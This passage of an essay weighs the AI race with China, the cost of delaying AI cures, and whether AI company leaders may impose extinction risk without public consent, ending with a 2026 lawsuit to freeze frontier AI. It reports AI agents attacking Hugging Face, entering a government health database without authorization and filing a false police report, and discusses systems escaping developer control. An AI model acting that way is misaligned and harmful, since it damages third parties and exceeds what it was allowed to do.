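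The argument is hardest to answer when the rival is an authoritarian government. A government that already censors and monitors its citizens could use very powerful AI to make its rule permanent, at home and perhaps elsewhere. Even someone who thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are about equally careful may see a large difference between either of them and the Chinese Communist Party.

Chinese companies are close enough to make the worry reasonable. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. DeepSeek's founder has said his goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive spoke in 2025 of a path to superintelligence.

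The Chinese government's intentions are less clear. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find no public sign that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They also don't see the kind of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the rivalry and concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." The US government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in such a race either, since it has let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China.

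That evidence should lower confidence that China is racing, but it can't rule out a secret program. A Chinese company could also pursue superintelligence without a government plan, as American companies have.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing would be a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. On the view that favors racing, each of two countries scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. They lower the score for a shared race to 1 because of the added danger of war, misuse and loss of control, and the score for racing alone to 3 because a lead may not bring dominance.

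Their doubts about dominance are well founded. A rival can copy a model by training on its answers, or steal it. They note that AI companies were thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only companies at level five can keep out the most capable state hackers. An American company that speeds up its work to stay ahead of China may therefore speed up China's progress too.

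But even with the lower scores, a country never does worse by racing. It scores 3 either way if its rival holds back, and if its rival races, it scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on the further claim that a country can influence whether its rival races. If the United States races because it expects China to, it gives China more reason to race, so the prediction can be self-fulfilling. They don't think any rival is certain to race, so they take no position on what to do about one that is.

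Rendall and colleagues also respond to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that the United States should build a "healthy lead" and spend part of it on safety when the danger peaked. They object that he assumed China would not start a war to prevent that lead and that the US government would choose to spend it on safety. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator in the United States.

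One proposal is to share safety research with rivals, as the United States did in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. This would bring China into Amodei's "race to the top" without requiring an American company to release ever more capable models.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how large a lead would have to be to matter, how that lead would become military power, and why Americans should expect to control an AI strong enough to make everything else irrelevant.

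China is therefore a good reason for the United States not to give up frontier AI permanently on its own. It's a much weaker reason for several American companies to race one another, since they could slow down by a few months and still be ahead of China. Amodei's plan largely reflects this by combining a shared slowdown at home with chip controls and talks with Beijing. Zuckerberg, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, instead called in August 2026 for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals."

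### What would a delay cost people who are ill?

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. A two-year delay could be fatal for someone in his father's position today.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent a third of those deaths, and delaying it by a year would delay all its cures by a year. The delay would then cause 20 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. If AI could prevent every death, the threshold would be 0.75 points. Counting future generations would make the threshold much lower.

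In 2026, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defended a more hopeful case for building. He compared superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone now alive will eventually die without a great medical advance. On that view, people might reasonably accept a substantial risk. But a patient should wait if the surgeon is quickly getting better at the operation, and Bostrom allows for a pause near the end of development.

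Slowing AI development by a year would probably delay cures by less than a year. Doctors and scientists could keep using existing models, and new drugs would have to go through trials either way. Companies could also put more of their computing power into medicine while holding back general capabilities.

The benefits are a strong reason to build advanced AI eventually. Whether they justify building it quickly depends on how dangerous it is. Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of catastrophe below 0.01%, can oppose any delay without contradicting himself, because no delay could lower the risk by 0.25 percentage points. Amodei can't make the same argument, because he thinks an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk." If that means a reduction of even one percentage point, waiting would save far more people than would die because of the delay.

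## Do the leaders claim a right to take this risk for everyone?

A surgeon needs the patient's consent, even for an operation that will probably help. The leader of an AI company could likewise be correct that advanced AI will save more people than it kills, and still have no right to take that risk for eight billion people.

No leader of a frontier AI company appears to have publicly claimed a right to take this risk for everyone. Several have said that people in their position shouldn't have that right, but they continue to make the decisions.

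### What the leaders say about their own authority

Altman has said the most about this question. In October 2016 he told The New Yorker that if he weren't involved, he would ask why the people in charge "get to decide what happens to me." He said OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a governance board, which it never set up.

*Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter against OpenAI's plan to restructure, collects several other statements by Altman. In the 2015 email to Musk that led to OpenAI, he wrote that they would obviously "comply with/aggressively support all regulation." In 2017 he said OpenAI was a nonprofit because it wanted to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole." In 2020 he said that if OpenAI succeeded, it might capture "all future value in the universe," and that no single group of investors should have that.

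OpenAI's charter says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary must act in another person's interest, as a trustee does. This is the closest any of the companies has come to claiming authority to act for everyone. The people a trustee serves can usually sue if the trustee fails them, but humanity can't sue OpenAI. According to the letter, only the attorneys general of California and Delaware could enforce the nonprofit's duty on the public's behalf.

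Altman's view of government approval has changed. In May 2023 he asked Congress for an agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could revoke those licenses. A month later he told a Bloomberg conference that nobody should trust any one person with this technology, and that it was important that OpenAI's board could fire him. The board fired him that November, and he was back within five days. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous."

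In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) again wrote in April that key decisions about AI should be settled through democratic processes, "not just made by AI labs," and that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny." He didn't name any decision that OpenAI would hand over or say who would make it instead.

In November 2025 Anderson Cooper of *60 Minutes* asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied. He said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and gave this as a reason for regulation. In September 2026 he wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used."

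In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he believes people can build AI safely. He added that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop."

That promise leaves the decision with Anthropic. The company hasn't said what evidence would change its mind, and outsiders can't make it stop by disagreeing. The condition is also weaker than it sounds, because someone can believe safe AI is possible and still think the world will probably fail to build it. Amodei has asked Congress to let the government block training, which would give outsiders much more power than this promise does.

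Hassabis has mostly talked about institutions. Early in 2025 he suggested an international AGI research center modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, along with inspectors like those who monitor nuclear programs and a body like the United Nations to decide how the world uses the technology. That April, a Google DeepMind safety paper said that AGI might cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity." It added that society, not Google DeepMind, should judge how severe a harm is when the severity is less obvious.

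Hassabis may not make the final decision even at Google. Alex Turner, the former Google DeepMind researcher, told the New York City Council that he had sent Hassabis 25 pages of proposed safeguards for a Pentagon contract. According to Gioino, Turner said Hassabis passed them to two senior executives, and Google signed the contract before the executives had finished evaluating them.

Musk called for AI oversight before he had an AI company. In the October 2014 talk in which he compared AI to summoning a demon, he said that national and perhaps international regulators should make sure "we don't do something very foolish." In September 2023, two months after he launched xAI, he said the industry needed a referee. He has said he takes part because he would rather be a participant than a spectator, but that preference gives him no authority over anyone else.

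Zuckerberg has said the least about who should decide. In July 2025 he promised "personal superintelligence" that each person could direct toward their own goals. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against five AI companies, quotes him as wanting humanity to keep control of superintelligence "so it serves rather than endangers us." His approach gives users a say in what their AI does, but people who never use Meta's AI would still be in danger if it escaped human control.

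### Three ways to justify deciding

A leader who keeps building could defend his authority in three ways:

- He has a right to decide, because he knows best or because the benefits are so large.
- He has no such right, but he will continue until somebody with more authority takes over.
- He needs no special right, because the law allows what he is doing.

Marc Andreessen comes closest to explicitly claiming this right. In a 2023 manifesto, he wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths, and that preventing AI that could have saved those lives was "a form of murder." Someone who believes this will think it wrong even to make a company wait for permission. But he puts the chance of catastrophe at zero, so he doesn't think he is asking anyone to bear a risk of extinction.

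Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk all say that others should have more control, but they still make the decisions themselves. That isn't necessarily hypocritical, just as a passenger may grab the wheel when a bus driver faints, although nobody appointed him. But we would expect the passenger to brake and let a qualified driver take over. The comparison is also generous to the founders because, unlike the passenger, they helped create the risk by choosing to start their companies.

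On this test, it matters whether a leader makes it easier for someone else to take control. Amodei's call for embedded evaluators and government power over training makes it easier. OpenAI's support for a ten-year ban on state AI laws made it harder, despite Altman's statements about democracy.

The appeal to the law fits Meta's conduct best, although Zuckerberg hasn't put it that way. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, has defended the general idea as "permissionless innovation," in which people may try new technologies by default and society deals with problems as they arise. He makes an exception when there is a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society, and executives who have signed a statement about extinction have helped to make that case against themselves.

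### The case against taking the risk

The moral objection is that people may not expose others to grave danger unless those others consent or a fair public decision allows it. A public decision has to be an option because it would be impossible to get everyone's consent, and nobody could drive to work if each person could veto every risk.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a rule that avoids this problem. Exposing a person to a risk is acceptable, he argues, only if it is part of a social system of risk-taking that shares the gains and dangers fairly and works to that person's advantage. For example, I may endanger you a little by driving, without your agreeing to each trip, because you may do the same to me and we both gain from having roads.

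AI companies' experiments have already exposed outsiders to harm without their consent. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs also cite an Australian government healthcare database that an AI agent entered without authorization, and a false report that another agent sent to the Philadelphia police.

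The leaders would die in an extinction too, but that does little to justify risking everyone else's lives. A drunk driver also risks his own life, and that gives him no right to risk his passengers' lives. The leaders also stand to gain far more wealth and influence over the future than most of the people they endanger.

### Driving, nuclear power and dangerous viruses

An objection to AI is too strong if it would also forbid ordinary life. Other risky activities show what society usually asks for in return for accepting a danger.

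American drivers kill about 7,000 pedestrians a year, or roughly one for every 34,000 licensed drivers. Most people who face this danger also drive, or depend on others who do. Elected legislatures set the speed limits, and drivers need a license and usually insurance. The system comes close to meeting Hansson's rule, though it isn't perfectly fair because people who never drive get less out of it.

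Nuclear power is a better comparison because an accident can hurt many people who had no part in running the plant. A company can't operate a reactor in the United States without a federal license, and the public can challenge the application at hearings. Since 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also had a numerical goal. For an average person living near a plant, the yearly risk of being killed quickly by an accident there should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents, or about one in two million.

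Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, or about 1% a year. That yearly risk is about 20,000 times the goal for a reactor. The comparison is rough because Hubinger was guessing, while engineers calculate reactor risks from tests of pumps and valves. But regulators wouldn't license a reactor if its operator could only guess at the risk.

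Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund. Insurers couldn't cover the worst nuclear accidents either, so in 1957 Congress passed a law that limited the operators' liability and set up a way to compensate victims. Congress has never voted on whether the public should carry the risk of an AI catastrophe.

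Research on dangerous viruses is the closest parallel to AI, because a small team can endanger people on every continent. In 2011 two groups of scientists altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. After a public outcry, researchers stopped such work for about a year. From 2014 to 2017 the US government refused to fund certain experiments of this kind, and then it required a special review. American laboratories must also register with the government before keeping the most dangerous pathogens.

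These rules have a large gap. The special review applied only to government-funded research, so a privately funded laboratory could avoid it. But few people would recommend the same gap in rules for AI.

| Activity | People at risk in the worst case | Could society recover? | Permission required in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | A few people | Yes | A state license |
| Nuclear power | Thousands, mostly near the plant | Yes, though some land may be unusable for decades | A federal license for each plant |
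| Research on dangerous viruses | Possibly millions, worldwide | Probably | Registration for listed pathogens, and extra review for some federally funded work |
| Frontier AI | Everyone, according to some of its builders | Not from extinction | None for training a model |

Frontier AI could therefore cause the largest possible harm, yet it faces the least demanding rules. The harm's irreversibility matters as much as its scale. Seat belts and drunk-driving laws came after many people had died on the roads, but no one could improve the rules after human extinction.

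A defender of the companies could fairly reply that AI also offers larger benefits than any of these activities, and that almost everyone might share them. Under Hansson's rule, this counts in AI's favor. A fair public decision would still have to settle whether the benefits would reach everyone and whether they would be worth the danger.

### When the most optimistic person decides for everyone

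Even a group of well-meaning people will take too many risks if each can act alone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper.

Suppose five leaders would each build superintelligence only if they thought the chance of catastrophe was below 5%. They study the question honestly and estimate the chance at 3%, 8%, 10%, 15% and 25%. Four hold back, but the one who estimated 3% goes ahead. Everyone then faces a danger that the five leaders, on average, put at about 12%.

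The problem gets worse as more people are able to act. Suppose building is in fact a mistake, and each leader has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it's a good idea. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* leaders goes ahead is 1 − 0.8^*n*:

| Leaders who can act alone | Chance that at least one builds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

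If three of the five had to agree before anyone could build, the chance of making the mistake would fall from 67% to about 6%, even if the leaders were no wiser or kinder.

Something like this happened in 1939, when the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep quiet about experiments that could lead to an atomic bomb. Several agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published its results anyway. The others then saw little point in holding back theirs.

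Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this situation should give weight to the views of others who could act but haven't. They could share their evidence, follow a majority, or each become more cautious on the assumption that whoever acts first has probably been too optimistic. Similarly, a bidder may win an auction because he overestimated what the item was worth.

The example probably exaggerates the effect for AI, because company leaders don't make independent errors. They read the same research and hire one another's staff. If all five were always right or wrong together, the chance of the mistake would stay at 20%.

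But a vote among the companies would not be enough to remove the curse, because their founders are a biased sample. People who thought superintelligence was too dangerous to build mostly didn't start companies to build it. Amodei and Musk don't sound optimistic about the size of the danger, but they have been optimistic about how much their own companies would help, and anyone less hopeful about that would have been less likely to found one.

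The curse can also work in reverse. If building were a good idea and any one leader could veto it, the most pessimistic leader would decide for everyone. With the same 20% error rate, five leaders would wrongly block it 67% of the time. So the argument supports a shared decision but doesn't show whether that decision should be to build.

### "Inventors don't ask permission"

Johannes Gutenberg didn't hold a vote before he printed books, and neither did the creators of the internet. If every inventor had needed the world's approval, many useful inventions would have come much later or never. People also tend to fear new technologies that they later welcome.

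This reply is a good defense of most inventions, including most uses of AI, but a weaker one for the few that could kill a large part of humanity. Society has let inventors go first when it could recover from the accidents and learn from them. Congress was stricter with nuclear fission. In 1946 it made it illegal for private companies to own the material for fission, and when it let them build reactors in 1954, it required a license.

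Governments have also sometimes taken enormous risks without asking the public. Before testing the first atomic bomb in 1945, American physicists considered whether it might ignite the atmosphere. Hardly anyone outside the project knew they had discussed it. But their calculations gave them strong reason to think the danger was negligible. AI company leaders have no comparable calculation, and their own estimates of the risk are much higher.

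### Stopping would decide for everyone too

Amodei's strongest reply is that nobody can avoid choosing. He writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits." A company that withheld a technology that could cure cancer would also be deciding for every cancer patient without their consent.

Failing to help people is still different from putting them in danger. Most of us think a chemist may stop working on a new drug, but may not test it on strangers without telling them. A delay would be irreversible for those who died waiting, but the rest of humanity could still end it whenever they decided it had lasted long enough.

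The reply also conflicts with the replaceability argument. If other companies would build the same AI almost as soon, Anthropic wouldn't deprive anyone of much by stopping. If they wouldn't, Anthropic's work adds a good deal to the risk as well as to the benefits. Amodei could say he means a halt by the whole industry, but one company can't impose that, and a government that did would have much more authority than he has to decide for its citizens.

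Building and stopping both affect everyone, so the reply is an argument for a public decision rather than for leaving the pace to the industry, which Karpf opposes.

### Does a government's silence count as consent?

The leaders can also point out that elected governments could stop them but haven't. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, puts much of the blame on governments. In February 2026 he said they were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth," and called this a "total dereliction of duty" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*).

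Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver carries about a 17% chance of death. That is within the 10% to 20% that Cruz attributed to Musk, so the comparison isn't far-fetched by the industry's own standards. It may still be unfair, because a player of Russian roulette gains nothing useful by pulling the trigger.

Russell is more forgiving of the executives. He believes each of them wants to disarm but can't alone, because competitors would take his place and investors would remove him. This is a poor excuse for Zuckerberg and Musk, who control most of the votes at their companies. It also doesn't settle who is responsible, just as a city's failure to police a dangerous road doesn't excuse the people who speed on it.

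One could reasonably call the government's inaction a choice. American voters elected Trump in 2024 on a platform that promised to repeal Biden's order on AI, and he kept the promise. Congress has heard warnings about extinction since 2023. A company that obeys the law and leaves policy to elected officials shows a kind of respect for democracy.

But silence means consent only under certain conditions. The philosopher A. John Simmons has argued that people must know that their silence will count as agreement, have a reasonable and easy way to object, and not suffer terribly for objecting. When a chairman asks a committee for objections and nobody speaks, those conditions usually hold. They are much harder to meet here:

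- A minority of senators or a presidential veto can block a law that most of Congress wants.
- Voters choose among candidates on many issues at once, and those who elected Trump in 2024 couldn't have known about the events of 2026.
- The public doesn't have all the facts, if California is right about how little OpenAI disclosed.
- Americans make up about 4% of the world's people. Congress can't consent for the other 96%, and no foreign government can directly stop a company from training a model in the United States.

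Lobbying further weakens the argument, because a company that helps prevent a law can't fairly treat the law's absence as public permission. Anthropic can therefore cite the lack of laws with more justification than OpenAI, Google or Meta. The Senate's near-unanimous vote against the ban on state AI laws is also little evidence that lawmakers wanted to leave the companies alone.

### What the public says it wants

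The best recent evidence comes from a survey of 2,140 American adults by the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. The survey ran from September 24 to 28, 2026, and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

Respondents could say that AI was developing "too fast," "too slow" or at a pace that was "about right." Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report the results:

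| Speed of AI development | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Too fast | 64% |
| About right | 27% |
| Too slow | 8% |

Majorities in both parties say AI is developing too quickly, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans holding this view (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The 22-point gap is much too large to be due to sampling error, since the margins of error for the two groups are 4.3 and 4.7 points (AP-NORC, 2026).

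About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Trump gives that competition as his reason for not slowing down, and Amodei gives it as one of his reasons for not stopping. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, told Ortutay and Sanders that she didn't see why the United States had to do something just because China was doing it.

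The survey doesn't show that Americans want the companies to stop. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want only a slightly slower pace, or may be thinking about jobs and schools rather than extinction. Almost everyone will also say human control is important when they don't have to give anything up for it. It would be more useful to know how many would accept a two-year delay in new medicines in return for a smaller risk.

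In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 American adults a more direct question. 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favored fast development without regulation. The survey probably overstates support for a ban, because the institute campaigns against building superintelligence and people are more likely to ask for proof of safety when the question mentions it. That October, the institute also published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was a scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in."

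The public doesn't have much faith in the politicians who might decide instead. In the AP-NORC survey, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. This distrust doesn't mean that people want chief executives to decide, though a company leader might take it as a reason to rely on his own judgment. The results that AP-NORC published don't show whom people would trust more.

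### The lawsuit to stop frontier AI

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a court in San Francisco, seeking action that legislatures had not taken. The nonprofits are Public Citizen, a consumer group; the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; the Alliance for Secure AI; and the Irreplaceable Education Fund.

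The nonprofits want a court order barring the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had when the nonprofits sued. Hetzscholdt (2026) reports in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* that the plaintiffs also want to forbid AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into more capable AI. Together, these restrictions would be much stricter than any Amodei or Altman has proposed.

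The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court stop a business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. It is a broad law because a practice can be unlawful under it if it breaks some other rule. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- pursuing recursive self-improvement;
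- developing AGI or superintelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance. Their complaint quotes the leaders' own warnings, including Altman's remark about the end of the world and Amodei's 25% figure. These quotations help show that the companies knew about the danger. They are weaker evidence that the danger is as large as the leaders said, although the plaintiffs also cite independent experts and this year's cyberattacks.

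A private group can sue under this law only if it has lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). That may be enough, because California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can sometimes sue on this basis.

Winning the order will be harder. Hetzscholdt thinks the evidence of safety problems is substantial, but objects that the complaint treats an incomplete understanding of AI as proof that companies can't control it at all. Doctors also prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work. A judge would need a way to measure whether a new model was more capable than the old ones, and might well conclude that such a large question belongs to lawmakers. The order also wouldn't bind Microsoft or any Chinese company.

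The case could test whether a legislature's silence amounts to permission. In 1999 California's Supreme Court held that judges can't use the Unfair Competition Law to forbid something the legislature has made lawful, but that failing to prohibit an activity isn't the same as making it lawful. The companies could argue that SB 53 permits frontier development because it sets rules for developers without requiring them to stop. The nonprofits could answer that requiring developers to report dangers doesn't give them permission to create those dangers.

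The nonprofits are unelected too, but they are asking a public court to decide after hearing both sides, whereas each company now decides for itself. Elected officials have also gone to court. California has sued OpenAI, Florida asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight other states sued it in October.

No court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims by mid-November. The companies also face a lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI down.
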